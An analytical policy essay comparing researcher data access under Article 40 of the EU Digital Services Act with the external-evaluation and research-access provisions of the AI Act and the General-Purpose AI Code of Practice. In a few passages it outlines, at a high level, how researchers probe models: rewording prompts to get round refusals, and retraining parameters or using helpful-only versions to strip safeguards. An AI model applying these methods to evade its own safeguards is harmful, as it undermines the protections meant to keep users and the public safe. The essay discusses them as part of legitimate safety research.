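# Should the EU require providers of the most capable AI models to give vetted researchers access, as Article 40 of the Digital Services Act does for platforms?

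## What does Article 40 give researchers, and what would a similar rule for AI models cover?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which dates from October 2022, is the European Union's main law on online platforms. It places its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly active users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services individually as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) lists Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search among them. Their providers must assess the risks that the services create, act to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 40, they must also give data to outside researchers whom a public authority has approved.

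The AI Act, a separate EU law of June 2024, has no such article. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Providers have extra duties for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, used to measure computing work). It calls these general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", shortened here to systemic-risk models. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises their providers.

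The Act states the extra duties briefly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code) details them in a chapter on safety and security that applies only to systemic-risk models; two other chapters cover transparency and copyright. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs (a signatory) can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while other providers must show it some other way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But the European Parliament and Council write in the recitals of their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office need not assume that a signatory complies.

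While the Code was still a draft, researchers and civil society groups pushed for stronger rights to study systemic-risk models. Article 40 was the obvious precedent, though how well it fits AI models depends on its details.

### How a researcher gets non-public data

Before the DSA, researchers' access to platform data depended on the companies' voluntary initiatives, which left "limited research possibilities", according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

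Paragraph 4 of Article 40 replaced that choice with an obligation. Under the final text published by the Council of the EU, a platform must give "vetted researchers" access to its data when the competent authority sends it a reasoned request. The research must help to detect, identify and understand systemic risks in the EU, or to assess whether the platform's measures against them work. These risks, listed in Article 34 of the DSA, are the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and civic debate, public security, public health, minors and people's well-being. For example, a study of whether a video app steers teenagers towards extreme dieting would qualify.

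The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that each member state appoints, vets the researchers. The coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU establishment makes the decision, and for many of the largest companies that country is Ireland. Researchers elsewhere may apply to their own country's coordinator, but that office only makes an initial assessment and forwards the application.

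Paragraph 8 sets the conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation, which in EU law means a university, an institute or another body that does research on a non-profit basis or with a public-interest mission;
- be independent from commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that they need the data they ask for, and for the time they ask;
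- use it only for the purposes in paragraph 4;
- publish the results free of charge.

Burnat and Davidson point to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law) under which civil society organisations that do scientific research may also qualify. Being a journalist is not enough to qualify. Approval covers one project, so a new question requires a new application. The coordinator can end a researcher's access if they no longer meet the conditions, after hearing their side.

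The platform does not decide which researchers get access. Under paragraphs 5 and 6, it has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change the request, but only if it does not have the data or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". It must also propose another way of giving access, or other data that would serve the same research, and the coordinator then decides within 15 days.

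Paragraph 12 gives researchers a separate right of access to data that anyone can already see on the platform's interface, such as public posts and comments. Researchers don't need a university post, and non-profit bodies are expressly included, but all applicants must still meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity. The platform has to give this access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. The weakness is that no coordinator vets applicants, so the platform itself is the first to judge whether they meet the conditions.

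### What the delegated act added

Article 40 left the procedure to a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that fills in a statute. The Commission adopted that act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), on 1 July 2025, and it entered into force on 29 October 2025.

Researchers apply through a single online portal. Each platform must publish a catalogue of the data it holds that researchers could request, with suggested terms of access. Neither the catalogue nor the terms are binding, so researchers may also request data that the catalogue omits. Within 80 working days of the application, the coordinator must either send the platform a reasoned request or tell the researcher why it will not, though it can extend this period in justified cases. If the platform objects to the request and the objection fails, the platform can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the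 coordinator can decline.

A request that a platform contests at every step can take about 33 weeks from application to final terms, and longer if the coordinator needs extra time or the dispute goes to court. The 80 working days come to 16 weeks. An objection and the decision on it can add 30 days. Mediation can add another 13 weeks, with 5 working days to request it, 20 to appoint a mediator and begin, and 40 to finish.

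The Commission went further than the statute on trade secrets. It wrote that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing data, but are a reason to change the means of access, perhaps by adding security requirements. The strictest means is a secure processing environment, a closed computer system run by the platform or a third party, in which researchers analyse data that never leaves it. Its operator must give each researcher an individual login, log what they do and supply enough computing power for the project. Platforms must provide the codebooks and changelogs needed to understand the data, and they may not forbid standard analytical tools unless the coordinator's request allows it.

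A platform that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under Article 74 of the DSA. In the years before the delegated act, Burnat and Davidson found that few platforms had a formal programme that met the rules.

### From records to a running model

The delegated act gives examples of what a vetted researcher can request: users' viewing histories, comments, data behind recommendations, advertising prices, results of experiments on new features, and archives of removed posts. All of these are records of past events. Article 40(3) also requires platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms to the coordinator or the Commission, but researchers have no right to that explanation.

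Researchers can answer only some questions about an AI model from records. Conversation logs could show how often people ask a chatbot for medical advice, or what it told them, but not what it would say if someone asked in a way nobody has tried yet. Many of the risks that worry safety researchers involve such untried requests. To study them, researchers have to run the model, probe it or change it, and how much of this they can do depends on their level of access.

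A researcher might want to know how much a model could help someone break into a company's computer network. With black-box access, "auditors can only query the system and observe its outputs", according to *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which takes the definition from earlier work by Casper and colleagues. The researcher could then measure how often the released model refuses such requests and test whether rewording them gets round the refusal, but could not tell whether a model that refuses lacks the skill or has it and doesn't use it.

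Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. This lets the researcher measure how firm a refusal is. A model might have a one-in-a-million chance of starting to comply, which researchers would be unlikely to detect with the number of test prompts they could afford, but which matters once the model answers billions of requests. White-box access opens everything, including the parameters, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. With these, the researcher can retrain a copy to find out how little extra training it takes to remove the refusals, and so how easily someone who stole the model could do the same.

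A helpful-only version is the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It lets a researcher test directly how good the model is at network intrusion when nothing holds it back. Using this version doesn't require a deeper level of access, since a researcher can use it through the same text window as everybody else. Someone with white-box access could try to make a rough equivalent, but the retraining costs money and may damage the skills under study. So a rule that granted "access to the model" without specifying versions could leave out the one risk researchers need most.

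The two routes in Article 40 map onto these levels fairly well. Black-box testing of a released model resembles paragraph 12. Anyone with an account can do it, but the obstacle is usually permission, because prompts written to provoke bad behaviour look like misuse and can get the account closed. Researchers therefore need a safe harbour, a promise that the provider will not sue, ban or otherwise punish people who test in good faith and within stated rules. Deeper access resembles paragraph 4, because the provider has to open up something the public does not have, and there is a case for a public authority to decide who may see it.

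Some of the DSA's other provisions would suit AI models better than others. A secure processing environment would work well, since researchers could study a model's parameters while they stay on the provider's computers. However, the security objection in paragraph 5 would carry far more weight than it does for platforms. A leaked sample of posts harms the people in it, but a leak of parameters would release the product itself and could not be undone. Personal data, which takes up much of the delegated act, would matter less, except where researchers ask for conversation logs.

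Delays would hinder research on models more than research on platforms. Researchers studying what a platform recommended in March can still use the March records in November. Researchers studying a model need to be able to run it, and the provider could replace it during a 33-week wait. A rule for models would need either faster decisions or a duty to keep old versions available to researchers.

The two laws also define "systemic risk" differently. In the DSA, the risk comes from a service and the way people use it. The AI Act ties the term to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and includes effects that are only foreseeable, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The Code's central examples include help with biological weapons and loss of human control over a model. If a rule for AI copied the DSA's list of permitted research purposes, researchers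 studying these risks would have to argue that their work falls under "public security".

The laws began to overlap in practice on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reported that it was the first chatbot to come under the DSA's top tier and that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the data access duty now applies to ChatGPT's search function, which they say has 159.1 million users. A vetted researcher could thus plausibly ask OpenAI which sources ChatGPT cites on an election. The same researcher probably could not ask for the model itself, because none of the Commission's examples of data open to request resembles a working model, and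 the DSA covers OpenAI as the operator of a search service. The Commission did write that the kinds of data open to request "may evolve", however, and a model's parameters are data in the everyday sense. The duty would not apply at all to a provider that offers its model only to other businesses and has no service with 45 million users.

### What the AI Act requires instead

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which means deliberately attacking the model to find out how it fails. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not specify who does the testing.

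Recital 114 comes closest to an answer. It describes adversarial testing as taking place "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". This is a weak basis for outside access because a recital helps courts to interpret an article but cannot create a duty of its own, and the words "or" and "as appropriate" let a provider argue that its own staff suffice. Annex XI, which lists what technical documentation must contain, similarly has the provider describe its internal "and/or" external adversarial testing, where applicable.

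An external audit can still be one that the developer pays for. Hartmann and colleagues divide external audits into second-party audits, done by contractors the developer hires, and third-party audits, done by people who have no contract with the developer. The DSA provides for both, with paid auditors in Article 37 and vetted researchers in Article 40, but the external testing in recital 114 of the AI Act could consist entirely of the paid kind. The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or body that tests a model, does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or managerially, and is free from its control. This definition sets a standard of independence but does not by itself give anyone a right of access.

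The remaining duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) do not fill the gap. Article 53 requires providers to write technical documentation for the AI Office, inform the companies that build on their models, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Researchers, like the rest of the public, are entitled only to the training summary. The Commission can inspect models, but for its own work as regulator. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues called the lack of researcher access a regulatory gap and asked for amendments, though they focused more on what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, than on the most capable models. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarify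 how public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation, but announce nothing similar for researchers.

Article 56, in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, allows academics and civil society to support the drafting of codes of practice.

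## What did researchers and providers ask for while the Code was being drafted?

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, including Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and Matthias Samwald, to draft the Code. They published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 14 November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December 2024 and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft drew 354 and the second drew 336. Providers also had their own workshops with the drafters.

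The second and third drafts came with notes on what had changed and why. The notes summarise the feedback but do not name respondents, so the positions of particular organisations have to come from their own papers.

"Outside access" could mean four different things in this debate:

- **External assessment:** the provider has outsiders test a model before release, and chooses who they are.
- **Research access:** researchers study a released model on questions of their own, preferably free of charge.
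- **A safe harbour:** protection for researchers who test in good faith.
- **Public vetting:** a scheme modelled on Article 40 of the DSA.

The drafters worked on external assessment, research access and the safe harbour. None of the three drafts put a public authority in charge of admitting researchers.

### Testing before release

Under the first draft, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". According to the notes to the second draft, some respondents wanted stricter requirements and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers objected that the field of outside assessors was too young, that external testing could turn into a system of pre-approval, and that it might be unnecessary and burdensome.

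The drafters narrowed the commitment so that a provider would need outside assessors for a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the expertise. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own tests and explain why. To address the fear of pre-approval, the drafters also let the provider disagree with the assessors' conclusions, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report on the model.

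The third draft made outside assessment the default. From 2 November 2025, signatories would need independent assessors for every systemic risk they identified, unless the new model was derived from a safe one or was at least as safe as a model already on the market. The second exemption would have required a provider to show, among other things, that its model had no additional capabilities and scored no higher on the relevant tests. The provider would also have needed enough insight into the older model. The drafters presumed such insight only when the older model was the provider's own or fully open-source.

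The assessors would also get fairly deep access, including, where necessary, the model without its safeguards, the probabilities behind its answers, its written reasoning and the ability to retrain it. White-box access was possible case by case, but providers were to give "the lowest level of access sufficient" for rigorous work. The drafters gave 20 business days as an example of enough time.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies data and AI, welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to "self-exclude" from independent assessment. But it thought the draft's safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since November, citing a narrower range of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers.

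Others wanted fewer exemptions. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025), Lisa Soder of interface, a European think tank, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search turned up no qualified assessor. They argue mainly that companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. Methods for testing models are unsettled, so a company has wide discretion over how to test and can use it to get a favourable result. They also argue that small European firms building on a model need someone independent to check it, because they cannot make a large provider prove that the model is safe.

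They cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that companies can't be trusted to check themselves. But Enron and Wirecard paid outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, who failed to stop the frauds. Those two cases are better evidence for making assessors independent of the company than for simply requiring assessors.

Microsoft took the opposite view in two papers to the German economy ministry, both in the German parliament's lobby register. In the later one, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* of 8 April 2025, Microsoft argued that the science of evaluation was immature, that there were few expert assessors of systemic risk, and that mandating external assessment would use up limited safety resources without clear benefit. It wanted the Code to encourage such assessment but not require it.

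Microsoft proposed encouraging providers to bring in outside assessors only if the model poses additional risks, the provider lacks the expertise to assess them, and it can find qualified assessors. In the second draft, either additional risk or a lack of expertise had been enough to trigger the commitment. Because Microsoft's version required all three conditions, a company with a large safety team would seldom be encouraged to bring in outside assessors, however dangerous its new model might be.

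The shortage of assessors was a real difficulty, but both the drafters and Soder and Oueslati had allowed for it. The third draft gave providers until November to find assessors, and a provider that found none could go ahead if it took the extra uncertainty into account. Soder and Oueslati added that a mandate would create demand and bring new assessors into the market. Microsoft called assessors scarce, but it also objected to the draft's criteria for evaluation teams, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience, because they could exclude people with other backgrounds. If the criteria were too narrow, as Microsoft argued, loosening them would have eased the shortage.

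### Research after release

A duty to use outside assessors does little for other researchers. A provider could meet it by hiring one testing firm before release, and still turn away every university that asked to study the model afterwards.

The drafters treated this kind of access separately, and its terms changed a good deal between November and March. The table compares the terms for independent researchers in the first, second and third drafts.

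| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "sufficient" access, as an option | "secure and non-restrictive" | through an API |
| Versions of the model | not specified | the released model | the released model and versions without certain safeguards |
| Support | "resources", as an option | bug bounties with money or computing time as rewards | free credits for non-commercial research |
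| Deadline for giving access | none | 30 days from a formal request | none |
| Protection | "assurances of non-retaliation", as an option | safe harbour | safe harbour, on four conditions |
| Wait before publishing | not specified | 60 days | at most 30 days, unless publication would significantly increase systemic risks |

An API lets a researcher's own software send requests to a model. A bug bounty is a reward a company pays outsiders for finding flaws. The December deadlines were only "potential" performance indicators. The drafters described these indicators as preliminary and dropped all of them in March.

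In November the drafters had left much of this open, and they asked respondents when "research safe harbors" would be appropriate. According to the notes to the second draft, few people objected to the measure at that stage, perhaps because it required so little of providers. The objections came after the drafters added deadlines and the word "non-restrictive".

Microsoft's earlier paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* of 10 February 2025, criticised that word. Microsoft said that giving evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request went far beyond current practice, in which providers admit "select assessors" under strict guidelines. It was combining the support in Measure 10.9, on evaluation teams, with the non-restrictive access in Measure 16.2, on research after release. Microsoft's reading was fair,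 because Measure 10.9 covered "all model evaluators (internal and/or external)", but it did not mention that the access was subject to rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse.

The drafters conceded on the wording, explaining in the third draft that API access would be enough and that providers could set stricter criteria for more sensitive models. This ruled out any general right for researchers to inspect a model's parameters after release. In December the drafters had asked providers to work towards giving more evaluators grey- and white-box access. By March only the evaluation teams could expect such access, and only where their work required it.

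In other ways, though, the March text was the best offer researchers had received. It would have required providers to run a research programme that included "helpful-only or base models". A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. With access to these models, university groups could have tested dangerous skills directly. Providers would also have needed permission to store and analyse the researchers' test runs. Without that rule, a provider could have followed a critical study in progress or trained its next model on the test questions.

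The safe harbour covered "legal or technical retaliation", which would include closing a researcher's account. Researchers would lose its protection if they deliberately disrupted the service, misused confidential user data, used their findings to threaten anyone or ignored the provider's disclosure process. A provider could instead have met the whole measure by publishing all of a model's weights, code and training data. A provider that released only the weights would still have needed a research programme.

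In its April paper, Microsoft asked the drafters to make this measure optional as well. For work with outsiders more generally, it suggested contributions to tests that the provider runs itself, policies on responsible disclosure (reporting a flaw privately before publishing it) and bug bounties. These can be useful, particularly for finding ways round a released model's safeguards. But the provider decides which tests it runs and which flaws earn a reward, and none of these would oblige it to give anyone access to a helpful-only version. Microsoft doesn't argue against a safe harbour itself in either of its papers, though making the measure optional would have made the safe harbour optional too.

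Successive drafts also weakened a second route for outsiders to study the models over the same months. The first draft committed signatories to "significant amounts" of exploratory work to discover unknown risks, and gave open-ended attacks on the model by outside experts as its example. The December draft proposed the share of the company's own staff hours spent on such research as an indicator. The March draft allowed providers to do the work "internally and/or externally", though they were still to involve academics and civil society in open-ended testing where appropriate.

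### Who would choose the researchers?

Soder and Oueslati called the DSA "a particularly powerful analogy" for AI models, but they relied on the paid annual audit of large platforms under Article 37, not the access for vetted researchers under Article 40. They wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, which would give a public authority some say over who is qualified. Accreditation would still not entitle anyone to test a model, since the provider would choose among the accredited firms.

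The third draft also left the choice of researchers to each provider, which would publish "clear and transparent criteria" for its research programme and judge the applications. The draft set no deadline for the provider's decision and offered no appeal. It also didn't require the provider to give reasons for turning a researcher down, whereas a regulator must do so under Article 40.

This could have mattered most to the researchers the safe harbour was supposed to protect. A group might publish an embarrassing study of one model and then apply to test its successor. The provider could not sue the group or close its account over the study, but it could reject the application, and the group would struggle to prove retaliation.

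In some respects the March draft was more generous than Article 40. It offered access to a working model instead of records, and a researcher could qualify through relevant work experience without belonging to a research organisation. But the free credits were only for research "related to systemic risks". By then the drafters had cut the list of risks that every provider must assess to four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Someone studying discrimination in a model's answers could still have argued that it was a systemic risk, because the Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights, but the provider would have decided whether it counted.

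### Could the Code go further than the Act?

Microsoft objected on legal grounds that the Act does not require external testing and that the Code should not add to the Act. In its April paper, it argued that recital 114 "explicitly allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate". Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, complained that mandatory external assessments were "already explicitly rejected during the AI Act negotiations". *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, a November news article in The Decoder, had pointed out that the Act did not yet provide for such audits.

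The providers were right that the Act contains no general duty to use external testers. But recital 114 mentions internal or external testing "as appropriate", and it does not leave the provider to decide what is appropriate. The drafters took the words to mean that only some cases call for external testing, which is at least as natural a reading as Microsoft's. They tried to define those cases in the second draft, "in line with our interpretation of Recital 114 AI Act".

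Microsoft had also warned against relying on recitals, objecting in its February paper that the copyright measures "conflate recitals of the AI Act with enforceable obligations". If a recital cannot impose a duty on providers, it also cannot guarantee them a free choice of who evaluates their models. The binding text is Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art evaluation without specifying who performs it. A provider that relied on its own staff would therefore comply only as long as internal testing counted as state of the art for the risk in question. The negotiating history that CCIA cites would count against reading Article 55 as a fixed mandate for external evaluation, but it would not prevent companies from promising more in a voluntary code.

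The case for research access was weaker, because such research is not testing that the provider commissions. The drafters could still draw on Recital 114, which, as they quoted it in the first draft, also mentions monitoring models on the market and "cooperating with relevant actors along the AI value chain". In the third draft they counted academics and civil society among those actors, which stretches the term, since a value chain normally means the companies that build, sell and use a product.

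Whatever the recital means, the Code could not have created a right like the one in Article 40. Researchers are not a party to a signatory's commitments, and a provider that doesn't sign owes nothing under the Code. The drafters described their text as "one way" to comply, which was a good answer to the charge that they were imposing new law. But because signing was optional, researchers would depend on providers' willingness to sign.

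Soder and Oueslati note that EU law requires outside checks on medical devices, machinery and large platforms, and ask why AI models should be exempt. In each of those cases, legislators put the requirement into the law itself. The examples are therefore a better argument for amending the AI Act, as Hartmann and colleagues had proposed in 2024, than for expecting a voluntary code to fill the gap.

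In another part of the Code, the drafters were already yielding to the argument about the Act's limits. The December draft would have required signatories to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and model reports. The third draft, in March, required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, a change the drafters made "to better align with the AI Act". Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, with one round of drafting left.

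## What did the final Code and the AI Office adopt?

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute reproduces online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives outsiders two ways to examine a model. Before release, a signatory must normally have independent evaluators test the model. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access so that they can keep studying it. Microsoft had wanted both to be optional. The drafters did not agree, but they let the provider choose the evaluators in both cases.

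### Testing before release

Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluation for each systemic risk the signatory identifies, on top of the signatory's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in that risk, experience in testing models and sound information security. They must also agree to protect trade secrets if they need to see any. The signatory may pay them, as long as they do not depend on it financially.

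Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators' access can include the model's internal activations, the raw scores behind each word it produces, its chains-of-thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a helpful-only version of the model. Evaluators also get relevant training data and past test results where appropriate, along with enough computing power and engineering support. The drafters kept 20 business days as their example of enough time. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

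Under one of the two exceptions, a signatory that cannot find qualified evaluators may go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception, for a "similarly safe or safer" model, is likely to matter more. The provider compares the new model with a reference model for each risk. It must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and the new model must score no higher on short tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, though the provider may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk. Flagship models will rarely qualify, since companies usually release them because they can do more, but cheaper variants often could.

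A model can serve as the reference model if it has been through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has its report. Read literally, that includes a model that was itself exempt from external testing, so a provider could release a series of slightly stronger models, each compared with the one before, without an outsider testing any of them after the first. Models released before 10 July 2025 can serve as reference models without any assessment under the Code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

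The AI Office can check how a provider uses these exceptions because every signatory must send it a report on each new model. The report must include any available reports from external evaluators and explain why the provider chose those evaluators. A provider that used no external evaluators must justify that. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Evaluators decide whether to publish their own findings, subject to any confidentiality terms they have accepted.

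### Access after release

Measure 3.5 is the closest the Code comes to Article 40. It requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to three things:

- the most capable released version of the model, judged by the risk in question;
- that version's chains-of-thought, if available;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, if one exists.

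The provider can grant this access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies or by releasing the parameters. Unlike Appendix 3.4, the measure does not mention activations or raw scores, so an evaluator can look inside the model only if the provider allows it. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

Evaluators apply to the provider, which must publish "suitable criteria" for judging applications. It may set stricter criteria for the version with few safeguards than for the released one. The Code does not define an adequate number of evaluators, set a deadline for decisions or require reasons for a refusal. It does say that signatories should interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, so a provider would find it hard to defend admitting a single friendly laboratory. But any objection would have to come from the AI Office, because a rejected applicant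 cannot appeal.

The final Code keeps the March draft's safe harbour and its four conditions, on disruption, user data, threats and the disclosure of flaws. It adds a fifth, that evaluators must not deliberately endanger the public through their access. The provider's disclosure procedure cannot let it delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them. A longer delay is allowed only where "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

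Researchers also lost some control over their test runs between March and July. Under the final text, a provider can store and analyse the runs without the researchers' permission if its purpose is to assess or reduce systemic risk. It still needs permission to train on them.

The safe harbour also seems to cover only evaluators the provider has admitted. A doctoral student who tests the same model through an ordinary account is still bound by the terms of use and can lose the account for breaking them.

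The table compares Measure 3.5 with the route for vetted researchers in Article 40(4) of the DSA.

| | Measure 3.5 of the Code | Article 40(4) of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | the provider, using criteria it publishes | the Digital Services Coordinator |
| Who qualifies | people or bodies independent of the provider that meet its criteria | researchers in research organisations who meet the conditions in the law |
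| What they can study | a working model, including a version with few safeguards | non-public data that the platform holds |
| Which risks count | four named risks, plus any others the provider identifies as systemic | the risks listed in Article 34, including harm to fundamental rights |
| Refusal and appeal | no deadline, no duty to give reasons, no appeal | the coordinator normally decides within 80 working days and gives reasons for a refusal; the platform can object on limited grounds |
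| Publication | the provider can delay it by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases | researchers must publish their results free of charge |
| Sanction | none for breaching the Code alone; fines of up to 3% of yearly sales for breaching the AI Act | fines of up to 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |

The Commission would find it difficult to fine a signatory solely for turning every researcher away. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Ignoring part of it isn't conclusive evidence of a breach either. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed to meet a duty in the Act itself, such as the duty to assess systemic risks, and Article 55 does not mention researchers.

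### How two requests would fare

Suppose two teams at the same university want to study the same released model, whose provider has signed the safety chapter. One team wants to know whether the model can shift voters' opinions over a long conversation, and needs a helpful-only version because the released model refuses to write some of the propaganda. The other wants to know whether the model rates job applicants differently when only the name on the CV changes.

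Appendix 1.4 names four risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation. The definition covers the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs of large populations, so the team's study of voters clearly falls within it. The provider must run an application process for this kind of work unless it considers the model similarly safe with regard to manipulation. If it admits the team, the researchers get the helpful-only version of the model for free and ordinarily wait at most six weeks to publish. The team has no remedy if the provider chooses other evaluators instead.

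Discrimination is not one of the four, but Appendix 1.1 includes it in a longer set of examples that signatories must consider when they look for further systemic risks. To count as systemic, a risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The provider could argue that much weaker models also treat names unequally, so the risk is not specific to advanced ones. The team could reply that a stronger model will screen far more applicants with less supervision. Both views are defensible, but the provider decides, and if it concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, Measure 3.5 gives the team nothing.

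The team studying discrimination could still do much of its work, because it could buy ordinary access, submit thousands of CVs and compare the answers without a special version of the model. But it would have to pay for the queries and would have no safe harbour if the provider objected to the study.

Suppose the EU had copied Article 40(4) into the AI Act, replacing access to data with access to a model. Both teams would apply to a public authority. The study of voters would qualify under elections and civic debate, and the study of CVs under fundamental rights. The provider could object on security grounds to releasing the helpful-only version, and the authority might then require the team to work in a secure environment. The provider would find it harder to object to the CV study on those grounds, because it uses a version already on sale.

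But both teams might wait months on the DSA's timetable, while a willing provider could admit the manipulation team under the Code within days. Whether the discrimination team got access would also depend on how legislators defined the permitted research. If they used the AI Act's definition of systemic risk instead of the DSA's list, the team would face the same argument about capabilities, but before a public authority.

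### Who has signed

All of this applies only to providers that sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, which contains Measure 3.5. Many of the other signatories are smaller firms to which the safety chapter may never apply. The chapter's chairs assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties for systemic-risk models.

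Meta has not signed the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025 and said that the Code went far beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either, although researchers can download many of their models and study them without permission. None of the three has to offer researchers an application process or a safe harbour.

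Signing the Code is also weak evidence of what a provider does in practice. The Commission's list does not show which signatories have published criteria under Measure 3.5 or whom they have admitted, and the Code does not require them to publish how many applications they receive or reject. Their reports to the AI Office need only describe the access of evaluators who took part in the formal risk assessment, so the AI Office has to request any other information about access.

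### What the Commission can demand for itself

The Commission itself has much stronger rights of access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that refuses access.

The European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) on 20 July 2026. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (parameters) and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can see, and for access beyond that. It can set a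 deadline and make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

Providers can raise concerns about an appointed expert's independence or qualifications, but they cannot veto the appointment. The Commission must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but the most experienced evaluators may be among the hardest to appoint, because few people have tested the most advanced models in depth without a contract with the company that made them.

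University researchers can take part in these evaluations, because the Commission may directly appoint members of its Scientific Panel to carry them out. The Commission announced the panel of 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and most of them work in academia, according to its *AI Scientific Panel*. An appointed expert works on the Commission's behalf to answer a question the Commission has chosen. The expert must keep sensitive information confidential and has no right under the rules to publish. A vetted researcher under the DSA, by contrast, proposes the question and must publish the answer, so other researchers can check it and the public can use it.

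The Commission also cannot pursue every question that researchers would. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. A year earlier, the chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit alone. A unit of 36 has good reason to concentrate on suspected breaches and the gravest risks, so the study of CVs would probably have to wait.

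### Enforcement since August 2026

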